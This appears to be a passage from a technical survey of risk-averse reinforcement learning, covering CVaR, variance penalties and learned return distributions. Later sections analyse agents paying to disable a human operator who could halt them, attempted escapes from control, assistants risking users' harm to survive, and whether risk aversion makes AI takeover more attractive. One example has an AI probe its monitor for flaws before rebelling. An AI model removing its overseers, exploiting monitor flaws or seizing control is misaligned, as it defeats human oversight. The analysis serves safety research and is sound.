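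An agent that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean never gambles without the sensor. With the sensor and the same objective, it gambles on four plays in five. It gambles whenever the chance of a loss, given everything it observes, is below about 0.9 percent. That is reasonable if the sensor works. But a penalty on spread ignores harm that is certain, so the better an agent can predict the harm its actions cause, the less of that harm the penalty covers.

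### Noise from inputs, models and other agents

Extra inputs help in the same way in other prediction tasks. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes two classes that overlap when a program knows one feature of each object and separate cleanly when it knows a second. Memory can also supply missing information. In Rawat's machine example, an agent that can't see wear can still tell that the machine is worn if it remembers earning only 0.2 the last time it kept the machine.

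A model can also be too simple for the inputs it has. Suppose an input x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the return is x². The best straight-line fit is flat at 2/3, which leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.47, however much data is collected. A quadratic model predicts every return exactly. *Position* (2025) describes one school of thought that calls such leftover error aleatoric, because no model in the chosen class can remove it, and another that calls it epistemic, because a better class would.

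When several agents learn together, each agent's random choices are noise to the others. In *Ensemble-MIX*, Danino and Shimkin (2025) made agents' choices more random in a simulated predator–prey game. This raised the variance across an ensemble of value estimates, a common measure of ignorance, by 44 percent. Such noise would shrink if the other agents settled on predictable policies.

An agent also makes noise of its own, as QR-DQN did when it explored at random on the windy cliff. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) shows that learning can add noise too. While an agent is improving its policy, small errors in its value estimates keep changing which actions it prefers, so its learning targets vary even in a deterministic environment. Özalp counts this variation as aleatoric and penalises it to stop the agent from overestimating its returns. The penalty makes the agent avoid both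 real randomness and variation caused by its own training.

This relativity has limits. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees that a die roll is random only to a model that ignores the details of the throw, but adds that the theories of fundamental physics include some randomness that a richer model would not remove. Few of the experiments described so far involve randomness of that kind. Most use simulators, whose random numbers are all determined by a starting value called a seed.

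### Is the distinction still useful?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough criticism in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, where they argue that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the present model's estimate of that uncertainty. These quantities agree only in special cases, and the estimate can be far off when data are limited. This matters because a real agent acts on its present estimate, while the argument for lasting caution concerns the uncertainty that remains after unlimited data.

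Bickford Smith and colleagues would define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects even after choosing the best action given its beliefs. How much of it is reducible depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the decision-maker gathers data. In the card version of the gamble, an agent that knows the odds expects a return of 7. Another thousand plays would not reduce its uncertainty or raise that figure, but looking at the top card before each play would remove all of the uncertainty and raise the expected return to 9.4.

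Whether more data reduces ignorance also depends on where the data come from. The central example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* can be described with two levers. The first pays at random. The second either always pays or never pays, as decided once by a hidden coin flip. An agent whose data all come from the first lever could pull it a million more times and learn nothing about the second, but one pull of the second would reveal whether it pays. The paper therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data removes from ignorance that only a new source of data removes. It also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can fall to zero while the second kind of ignorance remains.

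Defenders of the two-way distinction accept that it is relative. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) follows the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in holding that the distinction is clear only within a stated model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* explains that the distinction is useful when an agent can wait, refuse or gather information, because the agent needs to know whether doing so would help. The source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to act immediately.

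The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but their scheme still divides uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts once someone specifies the loss, the learning method and the data.

The premise that return noise doesn't shrink holds if the agent's inputs, its class of models and the behaviour of other agents all stay fixed. But developers give agents better sensors, longer memories and larger models, and each of these can let the agent predict what was previously noise. Some noise will probably remain, for example when an opponent deliberately randomises. So caution about chance may survive any amount of further data but weaken as the agent becomes more capable.

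### An audit of learned distributions

Even where chance is real, an agent can respond to it only through its estimates. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (July 2026) audited such estimates by training 33 QR-DQN, C51 and IQN agents on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix, then comparing the return distributions they learned with the returns that followed.

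In the audit, Prasad looked for states where an agent's two best actions seemed to offer a trade-off between risks. He measured each trade-off as the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles, minus the gap between their means. For the running gamble and the safe action, the average gap is 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.8 and the means differ by 3, so the trade-off is 4.8. It would be zero if one action were at least as good as the other at every quantile, and every sensible risk measure would then rank the two actions the same way.

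For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by the size of the predicted trade-off, and tested 49 of them from all parts of the ranking. The simulator restarted from each state 2,000 times for each of the two actions, with the agent then playing on as usual. Prasad counted a prediction as refuted if it was larger than the observed returns could plausibly support, and as confirmed if the observed trade-off was too large to be sampling noise. The table gives the share of predictions refuted among the top 2 percent of each ranking:

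| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,617 predictions was confirmed. The predicted and observed trade-offs were almost uncorrelated. Of QR-DQN's largest predictions, 79 percent were refuted in their original states, compared with 81 percent after Prasad shuffled the predictions at random among the tested states, so the agents located risk no better than chance. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, yet the network still predicted a trade-off.

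The same method gave the opposite result in a corridor that Prasad built as a control. At each of ten steps, the agent chose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a coin flip with the same mean, and it could see the size of every flip in advance. Predicted and observed trade-offs correlated at 0.92, and the audit confirmed 97 percent of the tested cases. When an agent's CVaR ranking favoured one action, that action was almost always the safer one. The results were nearly as good with gambles as small as 0.05. QR-DQN can therefore learn return distributions well when the risk is simple and visible.

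Prasad attributes the failures in the games to the agents learning from their own changing estimates of later returns. The same type of network could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly. More training did not help. False trade-offs in Breakout were as common after 3 million steps as after half a million, and the largest predictions grew in all 15 QR-DQN runs. Agents that differed only in their random starting point also predicted trade-offs in different places. Caution based on the spread of returns these agents predict could last throughout training, but it would reflect neither chance nor ignorance that more data was removing.

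Using the distributions to choose actions had mixed results. Prasad took highly ranked states where one action had a better true CVaR at level 0.1. An action can have a better CVaR simply because it is better overall. In Breakout, QR-DQN's CVaR ranking picked that action 81 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest it did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the mean, and in Asterix it did about as well as chance. C51's CVaR ranking did worse than the mean in all three games. Prasad found no sign a user could check in advance to predict whether the CVaR ranking would help.

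Three fixes also failed to solve the problem. Agents trained to maximise CVaR made as many false predictions. An ensemble of five made fewer, and 8 of its predictions were confirmed in Breakout, but none were confirmed in the other games. Rescaling the predictions reduced the number of false ones, but only by making the predicted trade-offs too small to matter.

Copying a simulator also copies its random number generator, so every restart from the copy draws the same random numbers and plays out the same way. Prasad copied the generator this way in the first attempt at the audit and wrongly concluded that all the predicted risk was false. In the second attempt, with 200 restarts per action, sampling noise alone made two-thirds of the predictions look confirmed.

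The final audit is strong evidence against trusting these three agents' risk estimates without a check, but its scope is narrow. It tested differences in shape between two actions' return distributions, so a network could fail it and still estimate the overall spread of returns fairly well. The three games also seem to contain few real trade-offs, so they mainly test for false alarms. Prasad had no task with known answers in which faint risks arise from complicated dynamics, and did not test methods such as UA-DQN that try to remove parameter uncertainty from the spread.

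### Why the tail is hard to learn

A cautious agent most needs to know the lower tail of the return distribution, where it has the least data. If it estimates CVaR at level 0.05 by averaging the worst 5% of its episodes, 400 episodes give it only 20 to average. To halve the typical error, it needs 1,600 episodes in total.

A disaster may also be missing from the data. Suppose a gamble returns +10 but loses 20,000 one time in a thousand, for a mean of about −10. After 1,000 plays, 37 percent of agents would not have seen the loss. To them the gamble would look like a sure gain of 10, and an agent using any risk measure in this literature would accept it. Although the loss occurs by chance, these agents would accept the gamble because they don't know the loss is possible. An agent needs about 3,000 plays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

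### Blindness to success

Scarce data cause a further problem for agents that learn by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy directly to make actions from better episodes more likely. In the standard version for CVaR, the agent plays a batch of episodes, finds the α-quantile q of their returns, and weights each episode whose return R is at or below q by R − q. These weights are negative or zero, so the agent learns by making the actions in its worst episodes less likely and ignores all the others, including those in which it did well.

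Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They illustrated it with a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. One time in five, a guard on the short path demands 32 points on average. The short path has a higher mean return than the long path but a lower CVaR at level 0.05.

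The standard CVaR agent never learned the long path. It sometimes took that path in as many as half of its episodes, but those episodes were never among the worst 5 percent. In most batches, the worst 20 of the 400 episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned exactly −32. The quantile was therefore also −32, so every weight was zero and the policy didn't change.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent can stay stuck like this almost indefinitely. If a share β of its episodes tie for the worst return, and β is larger than α, the probability that it escapes within n updates is at most

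n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With β at 0.25, α at 0.05 and N at 400, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they make it more certain that tied episodes fill the tail.

The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The agent starts with α at 1, so that it learns from every episode, and lowers α to its target over the first 80 percent of training. Meanwhile, a sampler makes dangerous conditions more frequent, for example by placing guards more often, and the agent reweights the episodes to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when it used both parts. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it remained blind to success.

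In a second test, the agent had to follow an erratic driver who had a 0.2 percent chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, so hard braking occurred in about 4 percent of episodes. CeSoR's average penalty in the worst 1 percent of episodes was 28 percent lower than the other agents'. The standard CVaR agent did worse on this measure than an agent that ignored risk.

Later papers propose alternatives to CeSoR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, which helps most where the two would usually act alike. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that starts out risk-neutral, as CeSoR does, can get stuck in the risk-neutral policy. Their agent keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that if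 the cap is the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, maximising the average capped return also gives the best CVaR. The cap is another form of Bäuerle and Ott's fixed threshold, and the step-by-step rewards closely resemble those of Muni and colleagues.

In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six of Mead and colleagues' training runs found the safe path, while none of the six runs of the standard method reached the goal. But the designer doesn't know the right cap in advance, and the results in the maze depended heavily on the lowest cap the agent could use.

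Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a quantile objective to the usual CVaR objective. They do this because CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, and quantile objectives allow an agent to learn from all its episodes. In another guarded maze, their agent quickly settled on the safe path, while return capping earned high returns but did not find that path in every run. In a simulated moon landing where one side carried a random bonus or penalty, only their method learned to land almost always on the other side. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

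Blindness to success is still a current problem. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (November 2026) lists it among four structural problems of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and offers a solution for tasks in which the agent only decides when to stop. Most of these methods make better use of the episodes an agent already has. CeSoR's sampler can also produce more of the rare, dangerous episodes, but only if the designer controls the training conditions and knows which ones to vary.

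## What a risk-averse agent will pay to remove variance

So far the agent has mostly chosen between gambles whose odds it could not change. An agent that can act on the source of the randomness can also give something up to make its return more certain. How much it will give up depends on its risk measure, and under a variance penalty it may even destroy its own reward.

### Throwing reward away

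Suppose an action returns 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the agent maximises the mean minus half the variance of its return. The mean is 15 and the variance is 25, so the action scores 2.5. If the agent destroys the extra 10 whenever it receives 20, the return is always 10 and the score is 10. It does slightly better by destroying only 8. The return is then 10 or 12, with a mean of 11 and a variance of 1, and the score is 10.5.

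The agent wastes reward because a surplus raises the mean in proportion to its size but the variance in proportion to the square of its size. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives the exact limit. An agent that subtracts λ times the variance has no reason to destroy reward as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). The return of 20 is 5 above the mean. If λ is 0.5, the limit is 1, so the agent gains by destroying some of that return. If λ is 0.1, the limit is 5, and the agent has no reason to destroy any.

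CVaR and exponential utility are monotone, so destroying reward never raises either score. Under exponential utility with β = 0.1, the action has a certainty equivalent of 13.8, which would fall to 10 if the agent destroyed the surplus. CVaR at level 0.2 is 10 in both cases, so an agent maximizing it would be indifferent to destroying the surplus.

Maccheroni and colleagues show how severe the problem can be with an investor who divides money between cash and one risky asset. In the asset's best state, which has a 10 percent probability, each unit invested pays 1.05. If that payment rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the mean–variance investor cuts its holding from 2.08 times its wealth, funded partly by borrowing, to 0.06 times. Their remedy is to score an investment as if its payments were capped at the level above which a higher payment would lower the mean–variance score. An investor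 who follows this rule cuts its holding only to 1.84 times its wealth and ignores any further increase in the best payment.

### Losing on purpose

In a task with several steps, the agent can also base later choices on the rewards it has already received. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a decision-maker with unexpectedly large early rewards may then seek losses to keep the variance small. In one example, the agent can end the task at once with nothing or take a step that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it takes the step, it then chooses between a further reward of 0 and one of 1. An agent that has to keep its variance at zero takes the step, accepts the further reward if the step paid nothing, and turns it down if the step paid 1, so its total is always 1. If it couldn't remember the first reward, it would have to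 end the task with 0, so being able to discard the second reward after receiving the first makes it better off under its constraint.

They also prove that finding the best policy under a limit on variance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In the proof, an agent gets nothing half the time. The other half, it passes a series of stops and must choose to gain or lose a fixed amount at each one. Its total is certain only if its losses exactly cancel its gains.

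Cui, Li and Shi study an investor who fixes the best mean–variance strategy at the start, in *Better Than Pre-committed Optimal Mean-Variance Policy in a Jump Diffusion Market*. If wealth later jumps above a certain threshold, the strategy starts to reduce expected final wealth as well as its variance. The investor does better to withdraw some money at that point, because the rest can still reach the original mean and variance. The withdrawn money, called a free cash flow stream, is a bonus. In their model, this opportunity never arises if prices move without jumps, or if prices move only by jumps and investors can hedge every risk.

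Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, proves that if an investor can withdraw money without lowering the best achievable mean–variance score, some withdrawal raises it. Earlier work had linked these withdrawals to the time inconsistency of mean–variance plans, but Černý calls the link accidental. Such withdrawals also arise with the utility function x − x²/2, which is time-consistent but falls once x exceeds 1.

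The investor keeps the money it withdraws, but a reinforcement learning agent's objective depends only on its measured return, so its choices don't depend on whether the surplus goes to its owner or is wasted.

### Penalties on every step

Some methods penalise the variance of the reward at each step, because it is easier to optimise than the variance of the whole return. This can make an agent avoid its own goal. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, tested such a method in a maze where each step costs 1 and the goal earns a fixed reward. One route avoids all randomness, so its total return has no variance. But the goal's reward differs from the rewards on the way, and the method treats that difference as risk. It replaces each reward r with

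r − λr² + 2λry

where y is the average reward per step under the current policy. Early in training y is about −1, because the agent hasn't yet found the goal. With λ at 0.1, a goal worth 20 then counts as 20 − 40 − 4 = −24. In their experiments, the agent failed to reach it.

Luo and colleagues instead propose penalising the Gini deviation of the whole return, which is half the average gap between two independent draws of it. For the action that returns 10 or 20, the Gini deviation is 2.5, so with a penalty weight of 1 the action scores 12.5, and destroying the surplus would lower the score to 10. Their formula for the Gini deviation in terms of quantiles implies that as long as the weight is at most 1, no quantile counts negatively towards the score, so the agent never gains by discarding reward.

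In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) describe a similar distortion in finance. A trader who sells a large holding tends to lose most at the beginning, because each sale lowers the price of everything still unsold. A penalty on uneven rewards makes the trader try to even out these losses, even though they are predictable. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore compare each reward with the expected reward at that step, so a sequence known in advance carries no risk, however uneven it is. One version of their penalty also grows more slowly for large windfalls, so the trader has no reason to throw them away.

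A variance penalty often works as intended. In a simulated puddle world, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty cut the variance of returns from about 3,000 to about 500 and left the mean return about the same. A penalty three times as strong reduced the variance further but lowered the mean slightly, because the agent avoided a frozen region too much. As in Abdin's satellite task, most of the variance probably came from bad outcomes.

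### Paying to remove an operator

An agent with a monotone risk measure doesn't destroy its own reward, but it may still spend reward to remove whatever makes its return uncertain. Suppose a task returns 10, but with probability 0.1 a human operator halts it and it returns 0. The agent can spend a fixed amount of reward to ensure that the operator can't intervene.

The operator lowers the agent's mean return from 10 to 9, so even a risk-neutral agent will give up as much as 1 unit of return to prevent this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that staying in operation is useful for almost any final goal.

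Risk aversion increases how much reward the agent will give up to remove the chance of a halt. With exponential utility at β = 0.1, the task with the operator has a certainty equivalent of 8.4, so the agent will give up to about 1.6. CVaR at level 0.2 is 5, because half of the worst fifth of outcomes are halts, so the agent will give up to 5. At level 0.1, the worst tenth consists entirely of halts and CVaR is 0, so the agent will give up to 10, the whole value of the task, to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing it.

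As long as α is at least the probability of a halt, a CVaR agent will pay 1/α times as much as a risk-neutral one. If the operator intervened only once in a hundred tasks, the risk-neutral agent would pay 0.1, the exponential agent 0.17, and the CVaR agents 0.5 and 1. All these agents therefore have less reason to act when the operator rarely intervenes, but the CVaR agents would still pay five and ten times as much as the risk-neutral one.

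A variance penalty can also lead the agent to give up on the task to avoid uncertainty. If the penalty is half the variance and the operator halts more than a fifth of tasks, the task has a negative score, so the agent would rather shut itself down for a certain 0 than carry on under the operator. It would still prefer removing the operator to shutting down if removal reduced its reward by less than 10.

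### Removal that might fail

Real attempts to escape control can fail. Suppose removing the operator does not itself reduce the agent's return, but the attempt fails with probability f, and failure gives a return of −20. The risk-neutral agent's mean return is 10 − 30f if it makes the attempt and 9 if it leaves the operator alone, so it makes the attempt if f is below 1/30, or about 3.3 percent.

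| Objective | Highest price for certain removal | Attempts free removal if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 1.9 | 1.6% |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10.0 | 3.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 10.0 | 1.7% |

The CVaR agents at levels 0.2 and 0.1 would pay far more than the risk-neutral agent for certain control, yet they accept exactly the same chance of failure. At level 0.2, CVaR counts a halt as five times as likely as it is, and it does the same to a failed attempt. The factor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

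10 − 30f/α > 10 − 10 × 0.1/α, or f < 1/30

This changes only when α is smaller than the probability of a halt. Leaving the operator alone then has a CVaR of 0, which can't fall any further, while a failed attempt gets more weight as α shrinks. The agent makes the attempt if f is below α/3, so at α = 0.05 the limit on f is about 1.7 percent.

Exponential utility deters the attempt more strongly because it gives extra weight to the size of a loss. When f is 1 percent, the exponential agent refuses if failure returns less than −19. The risk-neutral agent and the CVaR agents at levels 0.2 and 0.1 refuse only if failure returns less than −90.

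Risk aversion therefore makes an agent willing to give up more return for control it is certain to gain, but whether it deters an attempt that might fail depends on the risk measure and on how bad failure is. If a failed attempt only led the operator to halt the task, with a return of 0, none of these agents would have a reason not to try as long as f was below 0.1. Designers can also reduce the incentive to remove the operator by raising the return from a halted task. If a halted task returned 8 instead of 0, the CVaR agent at level 0.1 would give up at most 2 units of return to remove the operator. If it returned 10, no agent would give up any.

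### When the threat of termination changes the agent's caution

In the operator example, the designer chooses the agent's attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that the threat of termination can make an agent act cautiously or recklessly even if its objective is risk-neutral. Its agent faces a survival bandit, a task in which it repeatedly chooses between actions with random rewards. Each reward adds to or subtracts from a budget, and the task ends when the budget reaches zero or after a fixed number of rounds. The agent knows the odds and maximises its expected total reward.

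Termination caps the agent's losses at its remaining budget, which makes large losses seem smaller than they are. But if the budget runs out, the agent also loses all the rewards it could have earned later.

One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, exactly like the running gamble. Or it can give an extreme answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. The table shows the expected rewards, and what the assistant expects if it has one round left and a budget of 10:

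| Action | Expected reward | With losses limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moderate answer | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The assistant gives the extreme answer because it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10, although the user still bears the other 90. By the same calculation, an assistant in its last round prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

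In the general results of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the agent's attitude to risk depends on its budget and the number of rounds left. With a large enough budget, the agent is risk-neutral, because no likely run of losses can end the task. With a small budget and many rounds left, it puts survival first and accepts a lower reward. With a small budget and few rounds left, it seeks risk and ignores how severe the bad outcomes are. The assistant with a low budget and a long conversation ahead therefore asks for detail until it has built up some satisfaction.

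This caution would outlast learning, since the agent already knows all the odds, but the same agent can become reckless near the end of the task.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a small version on language models from early 2025. The player starts with $1 and each round can take a sure $1 or flip a coin to gain or lose $10. Over three rounds, starting with the coin flip gives the highest expected final wealth, $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, all chose the coin flip when the prompt told them to take their time, and the sure dollar when it told them to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning chose the sure dollar. With ten rounds, the sure dollar is the better start, and all five models chose it.

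The researchers present these answers as illustrations rather than statistical evidence. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns, so the reasoning models may only have solved the problem correctly. The answers don't show that the models cared about their own survival.

### Two ways to change the survival incentive

A larger penalty for the worst outcome has no effect on the reckless assistant. With its budget of 10, it already treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10, and would treat a loss of 1,000 the same way. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose raising the rewards of safe outcomes instead. In the last round, the neutral response that follows a request for detail would need a reward above 9 instead of 1. They prove that such a reward can always make the agent avoid a given outcome if another action is available that shares no possible outcomes with the one leading to it.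 Without such an action, they can't guarantee that any change to the rewards will work.

They also propose having the agent plan further ahead. In the assistant example, the agent stopped choosing the risky answer when the planning horizon grew from 100 to 200 rounds. They estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of continuing divided by how much the safer action improves the chance of survival.

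A longer horizon prevents recklessness by making survival more valuable, but this could also make the operator problem worse. If a halt also made the agent lose nine later tasks worth 10 each, even the risk-neutral agent would give up as much as 10 to remove the operator, instead of 1. The survival bandit doesn't cover this, since its agent can't change the rule that ends the task. It also assumes a single resource, known odds and perfect planning.

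### Measuring risk relative to inaction

Another possible remedy, sometimes called difference-making risk aversion, is to apply the risk measure to the difference an action makes rather than to the return itself. The agent compares each action's outcome with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

In the operator example, inaction means carrying on with the task and leaving the operator alone. If the agent gives up c for guaranteed removal, it is c worse off than under inaction in the nine cases out of ten where the operator wouldn't have intervened, and 10 − c better off in the tenth. Removal now looks like a gamble, while inaction always makes a difference of zero.

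This change lowers the most reward the exponential agent will give up to interfere from 1.6 to 0.65. The risk-neutral agent's maximum stays at 1, and the CVaR agents in the table will give up nothing. The CVaR agents also refuse any attempt that might fail, even if they would give up no reward to make it. If failure is equally likely whether or not the operator would have intervened, the highest f the exponential agent accepts falls from 0.9 to about 0.35 percent. Risk aversion now discourages interference, because the uncertainty in the difference comes from interfering.

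The remedy can also discourage useful actions. Suppose a car will crash with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing, and a crash means a loss of 20. Braking lowers the probability to 0.1, but whether the car crashes after braking is independent of whether it would have crashed without braking. Braking therefore causes a crash in 5 percent of cases. At level 0.2, the CVaR of the difference between braking and doing nothing is −5, while doing nothing scores 0, so the agent doesn't brake.

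Small side effects cause a similar problem. Any movement might change the chance events that follow, so that the operator halts a different run from the one they would have halted. If a harmless action reshuffled the operator's decisions like this, the CVaR of the difference at level 0.2 would be −4.5. The agent would refuse the action even with a bonus of 1, which would improve the return distribution at every quantile.

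Comparing the two return distributions quantile by quantile removes both problems, because the agent then compares its worst outcomes after acting with its worst outcomes after doing nothing, even if different chance events produce them. The harmless action scores 0 without the bonus and 1 with it. Braking also scores 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to refuse, but at this CVaR level it has no reason to brake either. The CVaR agents at levels 0.2 and 0.1 still won't give up reward to remove the operator.

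A deeper difficulty is that what counts as inaction changes as the agent acts. Before the task begins, doing nothing means never starting it, with a certain return of 0. The difference an action makes is then its return, so the agent will give up as much return to remove variance as in the original calculation. Suppose removing the operator lowers the return by 2 and the agent uses CVaR at level 0.2. Starting the task and removing the operator scores 8, while starting it and leaving the operator in place scores 5, so the agent plans to remove the operator. Once the task is under way, doing nothing means carrying on under the operator. Removal now scores −2, and the agent abandons its plan though it has learned nothing new.

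Here the inconsistency protects the operator, but only because the agent decides late. It would remove the operator before starting the task if it could. A designer could restore consistency by fixing one baseline for the whole episode, but the operator's protection would then depend on which baseline the designer chose. If that baseline were never starting the task, the agent would be consistent but the operator would have no protection. A baseline of carrying on under the operator would protect the operator, but the designer would have to specify in advance what that means in every situation the agent might reach.

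## Whether risk aversion makes seizing control more attractive or less

An AI that took control of the world could remove far more uncertainty than the agent that removed its operator. Whether risk aversion makes such a takeover more attractive is disputed. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. The AI dislikes uncertain outcomes, and very bad ones most of all.
2. While people are in charge, the things it cares about depend on decisions it can't predict or control.
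3. If it seized control, it could make outcomes more certain and catastrophes less likely.
4. It therefore has a reason to seize control that a risk-neutral AI lacks.

The argument for the opposite conclusion looks at the attempt itself:

1. An attempt can fail, and failure would leave the AI with little or nothing.
2. If the AI cooperates, it will probably make a modest gain.
3. A risk-averse AI values a modest gain almost as much as a vast one.
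4. It therefore cooperates as long as the modest gain is more likely than a successful takeover.

Both arguments can be right, because the case for danger concerns the world after a successful takeover and the case for safety concerns the odds that a takeover succeeds. Which consideration decides the AI's choice depends on those odds and on the form of its risk aversion.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

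Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes a detailed case that risk aversion would make AIs safer. They propose that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, such as money and computing power, and pay them for their work. The payments are a safeguard in case an AI ends up with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. Without pay, such an AI has little to lose by rebelling, because people would shut it down or modify it if it openly pursued its goal.

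Paying a risk-neutral AI not to seize control would be expensive. If it believed it had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, it would turn down any offer worth less than half the universe's resources. It might not believe such an offer, and if it did receive that much, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

Forethought therefore recommends exponential utility, 1 − exp(−βw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. In the main example, β is 0.01, so $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $400 has a utility of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

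Suppose a successful rebellion would bring vast resources and a failed one would leave the AI with nothing. The AI puts its chance of success at 50 percent. If it cooperates, it sees a 51 percent chance that people will pay the promised amount, x, and a 49 percent chance that they will pay nothing. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperating has 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). Cooperating is better if

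x > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.2

An offer of about $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if p is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the offer has to exceed (1/β) × ln(p/(p − s)). With β at 0.01, this gives:

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Offer needed |
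|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50.01% | 50% | $852 |
| 50% | 50% | no offer is enough |

Because exponential utility has an upper limit, there isn't always a prize large enough to tempt the AI to seize control, whereas unbounded utility would guarantee one. The AI also doesn't become more willing to take risks as its savings grow.

The exact value of β matters less than one might expect. With β at 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, but an offer of $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, still buys its cooperation at the original odds. Forethought thinks a very capable AI's work would be worth much more than that. But β can be too high. Once it exceeds about 0.07, the AI would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of receiving $394.

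### Conditions for a deal

The most important condition is that the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. According to Forethought, an AI has reason to doubt that it will be paid because developers control almost everything it sees, people often make AIs fake offers, and society may change radically before a distant payment is due. The proposed remedy is to actually pay AIs, in training as well as in use, and to make public commitments, perhaps through a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet the AIs' reasonable requests. Small payments help because developers can afford to make enough of them to establish a long record.

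Failure also has to leave the AI badly off. If a failed rebellion left the AI with $100 it had hidden, rebelling would have an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.82. No offer with a 51 percent chance of payment could match that. In *Risk Averse AIs*, a forum discussion of the report, Elliot Callender suggests that an AI could take power at little risk to itself, for example by gradually changing people's values without anyone noticing. An AI that could do this while collecting its wages would have little to lose by trying. Another participant doubts that such methods would work before AIs are far more capable.

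The odds in these calculations are the AI's own estimates, so they reflect its ignorance as well as chance, and an AI that cooperates may rebel once it learns more. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether the system that monitors it has a flaw, and considers it equally likely that it does or doesn't. A takeover will succeed only if there is a flaw. The AI has an offer of $800 with a 90 percent chance of payment, so it cooperates. If it could inspect the system unnoticed, it would find a flaw half the time and then rebel, even though its utility function and the offer would be the same.

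Part of this deterrent can therefore fade as the AI learns, even if its risk aversion never changes. Developers can slow this by making inspection risky. Forethought notes that an AI may suspect any apparent opportunity to take over is a test.

### Preventing catastrophes

Exponential utility has no lower limit, so it can make an AI care enormously about catastrophes. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, each dollar it spends raises the score by 1, and β is again 0.01. This AI would give up a near-certain gain of blue paperclips, however many, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

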